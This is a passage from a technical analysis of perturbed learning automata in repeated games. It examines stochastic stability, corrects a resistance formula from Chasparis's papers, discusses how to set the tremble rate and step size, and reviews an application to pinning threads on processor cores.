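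For any fixed ε, the theorem gives (A, A) and the mismatches a positive share of the long run, because a finite chain that can get from any state to any other spends some time in all of them. The chain can even return from (B, B) to (A, A). If the row agent trembles onto A, it earns 1, and with ε = 0.1 it goes on playing A forever with a probability of at least one in a million. If the column agent later trembles onto A as well, it earns 3 instead of 4 and keeps playing A with a probability of at least 4% (own calculation). By the paper's definition, all four states are therefore stochastically stable as long as ε stays fixed.

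This is consistent with the earlier finding that trembles push agents away from profiles that are not equilibria, because the agents still leave such profiles, but only after a tremble. As λ goes to zero, they spend nearly all their time waiting for the next tremble, whether they are at an equilibrium or not. A profile's share of the time therefore depends on how many trembles it usually takes for the agents to leave it and on how often they come back. The theorem reduces this to a calculation on the finite chain but does not carry it out. Chasparis acknowledged in the first version of the result that the set of pure strategy states can include profiles that are not equilibria, and he left their exclusion to later work.

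### How long it takes, and what happens at a fixed tremble rate

The theorem does not bound the number of rounds the agents need before the shares of time they spend at each profile are close to π. The finite chain can move only when an agent trembles. Lowering λ from 1% to 0.1% brings the long-run shares closer to π, but makes each move of the chain take about ten times as many rounds. With a very small λ, the agents' long-run behaviour could be close to the limit, but they could stay at their first profile for longer than the system is in use.

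The order of the two limits also matters. In the theorem, the number of rounds goes to infinity first, and then λ goes to zero. If λ goes to zero first, the agents never tremble, and where they end up depends on their initial strategies and on chance.

The theorem also does not cover any particular positive value of λ. In Matching Pennies, the result can reverse. If λ stays at 1% while ε becomes very small, the agents spend almost all their time near the mixed equilibrium instead of near the pure profiles, because trembles are then frequent enough relative to the step size to pull both strategies toward the centre (own calculation).

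## Which outcomes are favoured in the long run?

When trembles are rare and the step size is small, agents in many games spend almost all their time at pure Nash equilibria, though not always at the one that gives every agent the highest payoff. In the Stag Hunt, they spend far more time at (B, B), where each gets a payoff of 4, than at (A, A), where each gets 5.

In 2017 Chasparis derived predictions of this kind from a formula for how easily agents move from one pure profile to another. The formula is badly wrong for moves that benefit the agent making them, but a corrected calculation gives the same predictions for both example games.

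### Comparing profiles with trees

The finite chain moves between pure profiles one tremble at a time, and π_s is the share of time it spends at profile s. Chasparis calculates these shares with a method from the mathematicians Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell.

Draw the profiles as points and the possible moves as arrows. A tree rooted at s has exactly one arrow leaving every profile except s, and following the arrows from any profile leads to s. Multiply the probabilities of the moves in a tree to get its weight, and let R_s be the total weight of all trees rooted at s. Then

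π_s = R_s / Σ_r R_r,

where the sum in the denominator runs over all profiles r.

In the earlier example, a chain leaves its first state with probability 1% and its second with probability 3%. The only tree rooted at the first state is the arrow from the second, with weight 3%, and the only tree rooted at the second state is the arrow from the first, with weight 1%. The chain therefore spends 3/(3 + 1) = 75% of its time in the first state, as before.

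With two agents and two actions each, only one agent changes its action at a time, so the four profiles form a square. A tree leaves out one of the four sides, so each profile has four trees.

Replacing each probability P with its resistance, −log P, lets us add instead of multiply. Likely moves have low resistance and unlikely ones have high resistance. A tree with total resistance r has weight e^(−r), so a tree with a total of 10 outweighs one with a total of 15 by a factor of about 150. If the resistances grow in proportion to 1/ε, these factors become very large as ε shrinks. The tree with the lowest total then far outweighs the others, and the chain spends nearly all its time at that tree's root.

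### The published formula

Suppose the agents are at a pure profile and agent j trembles onto a new action that earns it u. Its weight on that action is now εu. By the lock-in product, the probability that it never plays anything else again is

∏_{t≥1} [1 − (1 − εu)^t] ≈ e^(−1.64/(εu)),

where 1.64 is π²/6. The approximation gives the right exponent for small ε, though not the right constant in front.

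Chasparis takes this as the probability that the agent ends up with the new action. The resistance of a move is then proportional to 1/(εu), where u is the reward the moving agent receives at the destination. The chance that agent j trembles onto the new action is 1/(n·m), where n is the number of agents and m is the number of actions agent j has. This chance does not depend on ε, so it does not affect the comparison.

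Under his Theorem 5.1, which applies to every game with positive rewards, a profile can be stochastically stable as ε goes to zero only if no other profile has a lower minimum tree total.

All resistances are in units of 1/ε. In the Typewriter game, a move to (A, A) has resistance 1/4, to (B, B) 1/3 and to a mismatch 1/2. In the Stag Hunt, a move to (A, A) has resistance 1/5 and to (B, B) 1/4. Leaving (A, A) has resistance 1/3 because the agent that switches to B earns 3, while leaving (B, B) has resistance 1 because the agent that switches to A earns 1. The table gives the lowest-resistance tree for each equilibrium (own calculation).

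| Root | Cheapest tree | Total, in units of 1/ε |
|---|---|---|
| Typewriter (A, A) | both mismatches → (A, A); (B, B) → a mismatch | 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/2 = 1.00 |
| Typewriter (B, B) | (B, A) → (A, A) → (A, B) → (B, B) | 1/4 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.08 |
| Stag Hunt (A, A) | both mismatches → (A, A); (B, B) → a mismatch | 1/5 + 1/5 + 1 = 1.40 |
| Stag Hunt (B, B) | (B, A) → (A, A) → (A, B) → (B, B) | 1/5 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 0.78 |

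The mismatches have totals of 1.25 in the Typewriter game and 1.53 in the Stag Hunt, higher than either equilibrium's. The formula therefore favours the better equilibrium, (A, A), in the Typewriter game, but the less rewarding one, (B, B), in the Stag Hunt.

### The theorem for coordination games

Theorem 6.1 extends the result from single payoff tables to all coordination games. As λ and ε go to zero, all stochastically stable states in these games are pure Nash equilibria. The theorem holds for any number of agents and actions and doesn't require a potential function.

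The printed definition of a coordination game contains a slip. Its inequality requires that an agent's best reply does not lower that agent's own reward. This is true in every game, including Matching Pennies, which has no pure equilibrium. The accompanying text makes clear that a best reply must not lower any other agent's reward. In 2018 Chasparis wrote the inequality for all the other agents. He also changed the definition so that, away from equilibrium, only one agent needs to have such a best reply, and at each equilibrium some agent must be able to make a change that leaves everyone worse off.

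The first part of the proof is sound. It lets agents make best replies from any profile that is not an equilibrium. No reward falls along such a path, and the mover's reward rises at each step, so the path cannot return to an earlier profile and ends at a pure equilibrium.

The proof next assumes that one of these best replies is always the move with the lowest resistance, which is not true in general. Suppose the row agent earns 10 from T and 9 from B, whatever the column agent does, and the column agent earns 1 from L and 2 from R, whatever the row agent does. This is a coordination game because neither agent affects the other. At (T, L), the column agent can double its reward by switching to R, and the formula gives this move a resistance of 1/2. The row agent would earn less by switching to B, but the resistance of that move is only 1/9.

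The equilibrium (T, R) still has the lowest total, 0.70 against 0.71 for (B, R) (own calculation). The moves are ranked oddly because the formula depends only on what the agent earns from its new action, not on what it earned from the old one.

### Testing the formula when both actions pay the same

There is a simple case in which the exact probability is easy to find. Suppose the old and new actions both earn u. If the weight on the new action is w, the agent plays it with probability w, which raises the weight by εu(1 − w). It plays the old action with probability 1 − w, which lowers the weight by εuw. On average, the change is

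w · εu(1 − w) − (1 − w) · εuw = 0.

The expected weight therefore stays at its starting value, εu. The agent eventually locks into one of the two actions, so the final weight is either 0 or 1. Its expected value is the probability that the agent ends up with the new action, so this probability is exactly εu.

With εu = 0.1, the agent switches with probability 10%. The product in the formula gives about 1.3 in a million, too low by a factor of almost 80,000. The exponential approximation gives even less, about 7 in 100 million (own calculation).

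The discrepancy comes from agents that go back to the old action for a while and then play the new one again. After the tremble in this example, the new action has weight 0.1. The agent plays its old action next with probability 0.9, but this only reduces the weight to 0.09. The agent then has a 9% chance of playing the new action, and if it plays the old one again, an 8.1% chance in the round after that, and so on. The probability that it plays the new action at least once more is 64%, but the product includes only the 10% chance that it does so in the next round (own calculation).

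The mistake is in Appendix C of the 2017 analysis. The appendix correctly shows that an agent that ends up near the new pure strategy must have played the new action at least as many times as in an unbroken run, since every interruption sets the agent back. It then replaces the probability that the agent ever makes each of these plays with the probability that it does so in a single round. But an agent can fall back, return to about the same weight and try again. The product of these single-round probabilities is therefore a lower bound on the probability of switching, but not an upper bound, so the claimed equality fails.

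*Corrections to "Stochastic Stability of Perturbed Learning Automata in Positive-Utility Games"* (Chasparis, 2020) is a page of corrections to the journal version of this analysis. The August 2026 revision of Chasparis's latest paper still uses the formula for an unbroken run when an agent moves to a better action, including in the rule with an aspiration level.

### Why better actions take hold

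Now suppose the old action earns a and the new one earns b. While the weight on the new action is small, the agent mostly plays the old one. Each play of the new action adds about εb to its weight, and each later play of the old action multiplies this contribution by 1 − εa. Summed over all later rounds, the contribution leads to an average of

εb · [1 + (1 − εa) + (1 − εa)² + …] = b/a

further plays of the new action (own calculation).

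An epidemic has the same arithmetic, with b/a as the average number of people each patient infects. If b is below a, each play leads to fewer than one further play, and the new action almost always dies out. If b is above a, the new action may still die out early through bad luck, but it has a definite chance of spreading. For small ε, this chance approaches the positive solution s of

1 − s = e^(−s·b/a).

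An agent that moves from a reward of 2 to a reward of 4 keeps the new action with probability close to 80%. For a move from 2 to 3, the probability is 58%. Neither probability goes to zero as ε shrinks, whereas the published formula predicts that both vanish exponentially.

The epidemic picture is an approximation for small ε, but a bound that holds for every permitted ε confirms the conclusion. The method tracks a quantity whose expected value never rises. Let

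M = e^(−θw/ε),

where w is the weight on the new action and θ is a positive number. After one round, the expected value of M is its present value times

w · e^(−θb(1−w)) + (1 − w) · e^(θaw).

When b > a, one can choose θ = (b − a)/b². Expanding the exponentials then shows that this factor is at most 1 for every w between 0 and 1, so M never rises on average. M starts at e^(−θb), because the weight after the tremble is εb. If the agent goes back to the old action for good, then w ends at 0 and M ends at 1. The probability of this outcome can therefore be at most e^(−θb), which gives

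P(agent keeps the better action) ≥ 1 − e^(−(b−a)/b).

The bound is 39% from 2 to 4 and 28% from 2 to 3. A better choice of θ raises the first bound to 81% at ε = 0.1, although the chance of an unbroken run in that case is only 14% (own calculation).

For a worse action, with b < a, the same method works with the sign reversed. Take M = e^(θw/ε) and θ = (a − b)/a². Again M never rises on average. It starts at e^(θb), and it ends at e^(θ/ε) if the agent settles on the worse action. Therefore

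P(agent keeps the worse action) ≤ e^(−(a−b)(1/ε − b)/a²).

If an agent trembles onto B at (A, A) in the Typewriter game, its payoff falls from 4 to 2. With ε = 0.01, the probability that it stays on B is at most 5 in a million. With ε = 0.005, this bound falls to about 2 in 100 billion (own calculation).

### Corrected resistances

The upper bound shows that the probability is exponentially small, but it overstates it. For a sharper estimate, choose a different θ at each weight w, so that M stays exactly constant on average at that point:

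w · e^(θb(1−w)) + (1 − w) · e^(−θaw) = 1.

The probability that the agent keeps the worse action then shrinks like e^(−C/ε), where C is the area under the curve θ(w) between w = 0 and w = 1. For a better action there is no exponential decay, so C is zero. The table compares C with the exponent in the published formula, which is 1.64 divided by the new reward (own calculation).

| Move | Mover's reward | Published exponent | Corrected exponent C |
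|---|---|---|---|
| Typewriter: mismatch → (A, A) | 2 → 4 | 0.41 | 0 (succeeds 80% of the time) |
| Typewriter: mismatch → (B, B) | 2 → 3 | 0.55 | 0 (58%) |
| Typewriter: (A, A) → mismatch | 4 → 2 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Typewriter: (B, B) → mismatch | 3 → 2 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| Stag Hunt: mismatch → (A, A) | 3 → 5 | 0.33 | 0 (68%) |
| Stag Hunt: mismatch → (B, B) | 1 → 4 | 0.41 | 0 (98%) |
| Stag Hunt: (A, A) → mismatch | 5 → 3 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
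| Stag Hunt: (B, B) → mismatch | 4 → 1 | 1.64 | 1.41 |

The published formula overstates the difficulty of every move. In the Typewriter game, (A, A) is harder to leave than the other equilibrium because the agent gives up more payoff by leaving. The formula gives both equilibria the same difficulty because an agent that leaves either of them earns 2.

### Pure equilibria in weakly acyclic games

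The mistake does not affect Theorem 3.1, which reduces the long-run behaviour to the finite chain, because its proof requires only that each single-agent move has positive probability. The tree method also remains valid. In the August 2026 revision, Chasparis defines resistance directly as the negative logarithm of the switching probability, and he points out that the tree theorem does not depend on how one calculates the resistance.

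The two bounds also let one show that agents concentrate on pure Nash equilibria in a wider class than coordination games (own calculation). This class consists of weakly acyclic games with positive rewards in which an agent who changes action alone always changes its own reward.

1. From any profile that is not an equilibrium, some chain of better replies leads to a pure equilibrium. Each step has a probability that stays above a positive constant as ε shrinks. The finite chain therefore reaches an equilibrium after a limited number of moves on average, however small ε is.
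2. At a pure equilibrium, every change of action lowers the mover's reward. The chance that the finite chain leaves in a given move is therefore exponentially small in 1/ε.
3. The share of time away from equilibria is at most the chance of leaving multiplied by the average time it takes to come back. The first factor goes to zero exponentially and the second stays bounded, so the share goes to zero exponentially.

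In every coordination game, best replies that harm nobody lead to an equilibrium, so the game is weakly acyclic. The argument therefore also proves the conclusion of Theorem 6.1 for coordination games without ties. It does not use the claim that best replies have the lowest resistance.

Ties at an equilibrium slow the concentration but do not prevent it. If an agent there has another action with exactly the same payoff, it switches after a tremble with probability εu rather than an exponentially small probability. The switching probability still goes to zero with ε, so the agents still concentrate on pure equilibria, but the time they spend elsewhere may shrink only in proportion to ε. Ties at other profiles do not slow the concentration, because the agents can still leave through a better reply (own calculation).

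In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent's payoff drops from 2 to 1 if it trembles onto A at (B, B), and C for this drop is 0.98. Under the corrected resistances, the long-run share of time spent at the other three profiles, none of which is an equilibrium, therefore shrinks roughly like e^(−0.98/ε) as ε falls. The agents concentrate on (B, B), the worst outcome for the pair as a whole.

The method also applies to the extended Matching Pennies game with the third action C, which has no Lyapunov function. Its only pure equilibrium is (C, C), where an agent's payoff would drop from 3 to 1 if it alone switched actions. The agents therefore spend nearly all their time at (C, C) when ε and λ are small (own calculation).

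### Which equilibrium wins

When a game has several pure equilibria, the trees also rank them. Better replies now have zero resistance in units of 1/ε, so the calculation for a two-by-two coordination game is short. The minimum-resistance tree rooted at one equilibrium has a zero-resistance move from each of the two mismatches and a move with positive resistance out of the other equilibrium. An equilibrium's total is therefore the resistance of leaving the other one (own calculation).

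| Game | Total for (A, A) | Total for (B, B) | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typewriter | 0.33 | 0.49 | (A, A) |
| Stag Hunt | 1.41 | 0.26 | (B, B) |

Both favoured outcomes are the same as under the published formula. In the Stag Hunt, an agent that tries B while its partner plays A still earns 3, so B has a fair chance of taking hold. An agent that tries A while its partner plays B earns only 1 and almost always returns to B.

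Simulations agree with this ranking. Chasparis ran the PLA rule on the Stag Hunt with ε = 0.06 and λ = 0.04, ten times for each of several simulation lengths. The agents played (A, A) in only a small fraction of rounds, with or without errors in the reward measurements. The results are consistent with both the published formula and the corrected one, because both favour (B, B).

Chasparis also gives a general rule for two-by-two coordination games. Let each agent earn a if both play A and d if both play B, with a > d. At a mismatch, let the agent playing A earn b and the agent playing B earn c. As λ and then ε go to zero, the rule is:

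- if a − c < d − b, so that (B, B) is risk-dominant, the agents concentrate on (B, B);
- if a − c ≥ d − b and c ≤ b, the agents concentrate on (A, A).

Both parts still hold with the corrected resistances (own calculation). Chasparis concludes that an equilibrium must be risk-dominant to be stochastically stable. He notes that this agrees with results on evolutionary models and with Peyton Young's work on agents that learn from a finite memory of past play.

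The rule does not cover games in which a − c ≥ d − b but c > b, and there the conclusion can fail. For example:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5, 5 | 1, 2 |
| **B** | 2, 1 | 3, 3 |

Here (A, A) is both efficient and risk-dominant. Against a partner who plays A or B with equal probability, A earns 3 on average and B earns 2.5. However, the resistance to leaving (A, A) is 0.58, because the agent's payoff falls from 5 to 2, while the resistance to leaving (B, B) is 1.28, because the payoff falls from 3 to 1. The agents therefore concentrate on (B, B). The published formula also favours (B, B), which has the lower total, 1.03 compared with 1.40 for (A, A) (own calculation).

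Risk dominance depends on how much an agent loses by deviating, which is 3 at (A, A) and 2 at (B, B). Under PLA, the size of the rewards also matters, because each play of an action reinforces it in proportion to the reward. An agent earns 2 when it deviates from (A, A) and 1 when it deviates from (B, B), so the deviation from (A, A) is reinforced more strongly. The agent also earns more when it returns to its old action at (A, A), 5 compared with 3 at (B, B), but this difference is too small to offset the stronger reinforcement of the deviation.

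For the same reason, a designer can change which equilibrium is favoured by adding a constant to every reward. If all rewards in this last game are higher by 10, leaving (A, A) costs about 0.033 and leaving (B, B) about 0.028, so the agents favour (A, A). For large constants, essentially only the two losses, 3 and 2, matter, and the risk-dominant equilibrium is favoured. But the costs are then so small and so close together that the preference becomes strong only at a much smaller step size. With ε = 0.01, which gave a clear winner in the original game, the two exponents differ by only about 0.5 (own calculation).

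The agents may take an extremely long time to reach the favoured equilibrium. In the Typewriter game with ε = 0.01, (A, A) is favoured, but agents that reach the worse equilibrium (B, B) first will in practice stay there. A tremble away from (B, B) has a chance of about e^(−33) of leading to a lasting change, so the agents would need more than a hundred trillion trembles on average to leave (own calculation).

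## How should the tremble rate and the step size be set?

The long-run theorems let the tremble rate λ and the step size ε shrink toward zero, but a designer has to choose positive values for both. Their ratio matters most, because it determines whether the agents have time to settle between trembles. In the published runs examined here, λ is too large relative to ε for the constant-step theorems to apply, though some of the runs still work well.

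### Two clocks

Suppose an agent has just tried an action for the first time and plays it in every round from then on, earning u each time. The probability it gives this action comes within δ of 1 after

log δ / log(1 − εu) ≈ log(1/δ) / (εu)

rounds, a formula that Chasparis uses in his proofs. At (A, A) in the Typewriter game, coming within 0.01 takes 9 rounds if ε = 0.1 and 113 rounds if ε = 0.01.

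The other clock is the gap between trembles by any of the n agents, which averages about 1/(nλ) rounds when nλ is small. Dividing the settling time by the gap gives the average number of trembles that fall within one settling period:

nλ · log(1/δ) / (εu).

For the two Typewriter players at (A, A) with λ = 1%, this is 0.18 if ε = 0.1 and 2.3 if ε = 0.01 (own calculation).

The constant-step theorems apply when this number is close to zero, because in their proofs the agents settle completely before anyone trembles again. When it is far above 1, new trembles occur while the agents are still responding to earlier ones, and the mean-field equation describes their behaviour better.

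The number of agents matters as much as λ. To keep the same ratio with 100 agents instead of two, a designer would have to divide λ by 50.

### Matching Pennies gives two different answers

In Matching Pennies with rewards of 2 for a win and 1 for a loss, the long-run outcome depends on which parameter goes to zero first. Let P and Q be the amounts by which the row and column agents' probabilities of heads exceed one half. With a constant tremble rate, the mean-field equation close to the mixed equilibrium is

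dP/dt = −1.5λP + 0.5(1 − λ)Q

dQ/dt = −0.5(1 − λ)P − 1.5λQ.

Its eigenvalues are −1.5λ ± 0.5(1 − λ)i. The imaginary part makes the strategies circle the equilibrium, and the negative real part makes the circles shrink. With λ = 1%, one turn takes about 12.7 units of time, or 12.7/ε rounds, and each turn is about 17% smaller than the last. Solutions that start far from the equilibrium also spiral into it, because trembling rules out closed loops (own calculation).

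The damping comes entirely from trembles that occur while the agents are undecided. In the rule that Chasparis and colleagues proposed in 2011, agents tremble only near a pure strategy, so there is no damping and the mean-field solutions near the mixed equilibrium circle forever.

Agents follow the spiral only approximately, because each reward moves their strategies away from it. Near the equilibrium, the standard deviation of each agent's probability of heads is about √(0.21 ε/λ). If ε is a hundredth of λ, this is 0.05, and the agents stay close to playing heads half the time. If ε is a twentieth of λ, it is 0.1. If ε equals λ, the formula gives 0.46, which is too large for strategies that stay near one half, so the approximation no longer holds (own calculation).

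When λ is far below ε, the agents stay at one pure profile until one of them trembles and keeps the new action. If the losing agent trembles, its reward doubles and it keeps the new action about 80% of the time, whereas a winner that trembles almost always returns to its old action. Play therefore cycles through the four profiles in the same direction as the replicator equation's loops. Each profile lasts about 2.5/λ rounds on average, or 2,500 rounds if λ = 0.1%. With ε = 0.1, the move to the next profile takes only about 60 rounds (own calculation).

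The long-run averages are the same under either order of limits, so a designer who records only averages could not tell the two apart.

The order in which the tremble rate λ and the step size ε go to zero matters less in games with strict pure equilibria, because agents near such an equilibrium tend to return to it whether trembles are rare or frequent relative to the step size. However, ranking several equilibria by resistance assumes that λ goes to zero first, so the ranking may not hold when ε is far below λ.

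### The six-node network

Chasparis ran the network game with ε = λ = 0.005. He tracked the network's shape by plotting the inverse of each node's total distance from its two neighbours. In a wheel, where every node takes one link from the neighbour on the same side, this value is 1/6 because one neighbour is one step away and the other is five. The nodes ended up in a wheel, the network that gives every node its highest payoff.

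He presents the run as a check on his theorem for coordination games, which he notes requires sufficiently small λ and ε. But trembles are too frequent, relative to the time play takes to settle, to fit that theorem. A tremble occurs at one of the six nodes about every 34 rounds. In the wheel each node earns 4.5, so settling to within 0.01 takes about 200 rounds, during which the six nodes together tremble six times on average. To have only one tremble per ten settling periods, λ would have to be about 0.00008, some 60 times smaller than in the simulation (own calculation).

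A tremble does not always undo the settling. If a settled node opens both links once, that option gets a weight of 0.02, which falls back below 0.01 after about 30 rounds. But that is about as long as the gap between trembles (own calculation).

The outcome nevertheless agrees with the theory, which predicts more than Chasparis's theorem. The theorem establishes only that the agents concentrate on pure equilibria, and this game has eight (own calculation). Two are wheels, one in each direction. The other six are lines, in which neighbours link to each other both ways except at one gap in the ring.

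The agents can leave a line without any node lowering its own reward. The node at one end earns 4.5 from its single link, and it earns the same if it takes that link from the node at the other end instead. Each of the four middle nodes can then drop one of its two links without losing any information, which raises its reward from 4 to 4.5. When all four have done so, the network is a wheel. In a wheel, any change lowers the reward of the node that makes it. The reward falls to 4 if the node opens both links, to 0.5 if it takes its link from the other side, and to 0 if it has no link. As λ and then ε go to zero, the agents therefore spend nearly all their time in one of the two wheels (own calculation).

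Frequent trembles have little effect on this, because the mean-field equation also has a stable rest point near each wheel. At λ = 0.005, a node at such a rest point puts only about 1% weight on opening both links (own calculation). The simulation is evidence that the rule works in this game at practical settings, but it does not test the limit in which λ is much smaller than ε.

In Chasparis's later simulation of the Stag Hunt, the time between trembles is also shorter than the time play takes to settle. One of the two agents trembles about every 13 rounds, and settling at (B, B) takes about 17 rounds (own calculation).

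### What each parameter does in a finite run

The table shows what happens when a designer raises one parameter and leaves the other alone. Lowering it has the opposite effects.

| | Higher step size ε | Higher tremble rate λ |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Agents settle in fewer rounds | Agents find better actions sooner |
| Noise | Each reward moves the strategy further | Agents play actions they have learned to avoid more often |
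| Adaptivity | A better action takes over faster once an agent has tried it | Agents wait less before trying it |
| Lock-in | Agents settle on a poor action more often, but also leave a poor equilibrium more easily | Agents spend less time stuck at any one profile |

Early mistakes depend strongly on ε. The table covers a single agent that starts undecided between an action that earns 4 and one that earns 2, with trembles ignored. It gives an upper bound on the probability that the agent settles on the worse action, and the time the average path takes to reach a 99% probability of choosing the better one (own calculation).

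| ε | Probability of settling on the worse action | Rounds to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | at most 12% | 23 |
| 0.05 | at most 2% | 46 |
| 0.02 | at most 0.005% | 115 |

Halving the step size ε doubles the time but roughly squares the probability of a mistake. For a single agent, a small step size is therefore worth the extra time.

With several agents, a small ε also traps them at the worse of two equilibria. In the Typewriter game with ε = 0.1, an agent that trembles away from (B, B) keeps the new action about 4% of the time, which is often enough for the pair to reach (A, A) eventually (own calculation). With ε = 0.01, the agents would in practice never leave (B, B).

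An agent adapts to a change in the game in two stages. The tremble rate λ controls the first and the step size ε controls the second. Suppose an agent has settled on an action that earns 2, and the game changes so that its other action earns 4. The agent must first tremble onto the better action and keep it, which takes about 2.5/λ rounds on average. That action then gains weight over a time proportional to 1/ε. The table gives the approximate total time until the agent plays the better action half of the time, and the share of its reward that it later loses to its trembles (own calculation).

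| ε | λ | Rounds to adapt | Reward lost to trembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 60 | 2.5% |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 1,600 | 2.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 2,500 | 0.05% |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.05% |

In the third row, which is closest to the setting of the constant-step theorems, agents spend nearly all their time waiting for a tremble, and a larger step size cannot shorten that wait. Agents that satisfy the theorems' assumptions therefore react slowly to change, even though the main reason for keeping the step size constant is to let them adapt.

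Chasparis points out that smaller steps reduce escapes from the favoured profile but lengthen the run, perhaps too much for an engineering system. He suggests using larger steps at first, for fast exploration, and smaller ones later. This suits a game that stays the same, but if the game changes after the steps have become small, the agents adapt slowly and may be unable to leave an equilibrium that has become the worse one.

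Such a schedule should also lower the tremble rate λ. If the step size ε falls while λ stays fixed, the agents move towards the conditions under which the Matching Pennies players randomise. The rules with shrinking step sizes and fixed tremble rates always reach these conditions, because ε eventually falls below λ (own calculation).

### Pinning threads to processor cores

The main application with published settings is computer scheduling. A parallel program divides its work among threads, and the operating system decides which processor core runs each thread. Fixing a thread to a particular core is called pinning. Pinning is hard to plan in advance because a thread's speed depends on what else is running on its core.

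Chasparis and Rossbory (2016), in *Efficient Dynamic Pinning of Parallelized Applications by Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, made each thread a PLA agent whose actions are the available cores. Every 0.3 seconds, a manager program measured each thread's speed in instructions per second, updated the strategies and moved the threads. All threads received the same reward, their average speed minus γ times the variance of their speeds, which favours placements where the threads run at similar speeds.

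In the first experiment, four threads shared three cores, with ε = λ = 0.005. One thread needed about half as much computing time as the others. The three demanding threads each settled on a different core, while the light one moved back and forth between two of them because both gave it almost the same speed. The theory predicts this, since an agent can switch fairly easily between two actions that give the same payoff. The improvement over Linux was small.

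The second experiment had seven threads on three cores, with ε = 0.003 and λ = 0.005. One thread joined after 120 seconds. The table gives the average completion time over ten runs.

| Scheduler | Average completion time |
|---|---|
| Linux | 524.6 s |
| PLA, γ = 0 | 514.1 s |
| PLA, γ = 0.02 | 499.5 s |
| PLA, γ = 0.04 | 497.3 s |

The best setting was about 5% faster than Linux. The standard deviations were between 8 and 10 seconds, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference. About three fifths of the gain appeared only with the penalty for uneven speeds, so the choice of reward mattered at least as much as the learning rule (own calculation).

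Chasparis and Rossbory chose a constant ε so that strategies could move quickly from one core to another, and they call a positive λ essential for adapting to change. Yet at their settings a settled thread trembles onto a particular other core only once every 600 rounds on average, which is once every three minutes in runs that lasted a little over eight minutes (own calculation).

Under their theorem, if the tremble rate λ stays fixed and the step size ε goes to zero, the strategies spend nearly all their time near the rest points of the mean-field equation. This is the opposite order from the constant-step theorems. The argument requires the game to have a potential, which it does because all threads share one reward. But the rest points can include mixed equilibria, so the theorem alone does not ensure that each thread settles on a core.

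Chasparis, Janjic and Rossbory (2018), in *Learning-based Dynamic Pinning of Parallelized Applications in Many-Core Systems*, extended the method to a 20-core machine whose cores form two groups, each with its own nearby memory. Moving a thread between groups can slow the program because the thread's data may stay behind. They therefore used a separate rule with an aspiration level to reconsider the group every 2 seconds, and PLA to choose the core within the group every 0.05 seconds, so that the threads could settle on cores before any of them changed group.

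Here each thread's reward was its own speed in instructions per second. Speeds were around a billion, so ε was set to 0.01 divided by 10⁸. With λ = 0.02, the threads learned quickly and trembled often. For a program whose threads ran at about 1.5 billion instructions per second, εu was 0.15, and settling to within 0.01 took about 29 of the 40 rounds between group decisions. But if 40 threads shared ten cores, at least one thread would tremble in more than half of all rounds, so the threads would never fully settle (own calculation).

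The paper proves that this game always has a pure equilibrium. A thread that moves to speed itself up always goes to a core that, even with the thread added, is less loaded than the one it left, and such moves must eventually end. If the cores are identical, the busiest core at any pure equilibrium carries at most 2m/(m + 1) times the load it would carry under the best assignment, where m is the number of cores. With ten cores, each thread therefore runs at least 55% as fast as it would on the busiest core of the best assignment.

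The paper also states that the threads spend nearly all their time near pure equilibria as λ and ε go to zero. Its proof combines a theorem for λ going to zero with ε fixed and a theorem for ε going to zero with λ fixed. Matching Pennies shows that these limits cannot be combined freely. The proof also treats the slightly shifted pure equilibria as the only limit points of the mean-field equation. But the mixture in which identical threads choose among identical cores with equal probability is also a rest point, because the threads' strategies do not change on average there. The conclusion still holds if λ goes to zero first, because the game is weakly acyclic and the better-reply argument covers it (own calculation).

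Chasparis and colleagues compared the method with the Linux scheduler on four programs, with and without other programs competing for the cores. Three of the programs had a fixed amount of work, and each row of the table averages the changes in their completion times over nine cases (own calculation).

| Threads per core | Average change in completion time | Range |
|---|---|---|
| about 4 | 5.1% faster | 0.9% slower to 16.9% faster |
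| 2 | 0.5% faster | 4.0% slower to 5.9% faster |
| 1 | 3.9% slower | 8.9% slower to 1.9% faster |

The fourth program ran for ten minutes at a time and searched for ways to pack items into bins. Depending on the conditions, it processed between 21% fewer and 17% more candidate solutions than under Linux, and the average difference was close to zero.

The paper attributes the losses with one thread per core to rigid pinning, which prevents Linux from balancing the load. Trembling probably adds to them. If ten threads each have a core to themselves and sharing a core halves both threads' speeds, trembles at λ = 0.02 reduce the average speed by about 3.6% (own calculation).

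Neither explanation fully accounts for the results of one program, an optimisation method modelled on ant colonies. With one thread per core and no competing programs, its average speed was 4.9% higher than under Linux, but it took 8.9% longer to finish. The authors suggest that differences in speed between threads may delay completion even when the average is high. Unlike the 2016 reward, the 2018 reward did not penalise such differences.

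## How does it compare with other rules that use only an agent's own payoffs?

Several other payoff-based rules reach pure equilibria in more games than PLA does, and some lead agents to outcomes that are better for the group. But many of them compare individual rewards directly, so even tiny measurement errors can disrupt them. PLA can learn despite such errors, though slowly. No rule that uses only an agent's own payoffs can quickly find a pure equilibrium in every game that has one, or stay at one permanently in every such game.

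### What no such rule can do

Game theorists call a learning rule uncoupled if an agent's behaviour does not depend on the other agents' reward functions. The agent may still know its own reward function and see what the others do. Payoff-based rules use even less information, so any impossibility result that holds for all uncoupled rules also holds for them.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved the best-known limit on such rules. In their example, three agents stand in a circle, each with two actions, and an agent earns something only if its action differs from the next agent's. Agent 1 earns *a* if it plays the first action against the second, and 1 if it plays the second against the first, where *a* is close to 1. The other two agents have similar rewards. The only equilibrium is mixed, and agent 1 is indifferent only if agent 2 plays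 the first action with probability *a*/(*a* + 1), which is 50% for *a* = 1 and about 52% for *a* = 1.1. Agent 2's equilibrium strategy therefore depends on agent 1's rewards, which agent 2's rule is not allowed to use.

Suppose that an uncoupled rule led to the equilibrium in every such game, and that agents 1 and 3 play each action half of the time. Any strategy of agent 2 close to one half is then its equilibrium strategy for some value of a. Agent 2 cannot tell which value applies, so its rule must keep that strategy unchanged in all these cases. Agent 2 therefore does not correct its strategy when it alone deviates from the equilibrium, and the same is true of the other two agents. As a result, the rates at which small deviations grow or shrink add up to zero, so the deviations cannot all shrink.

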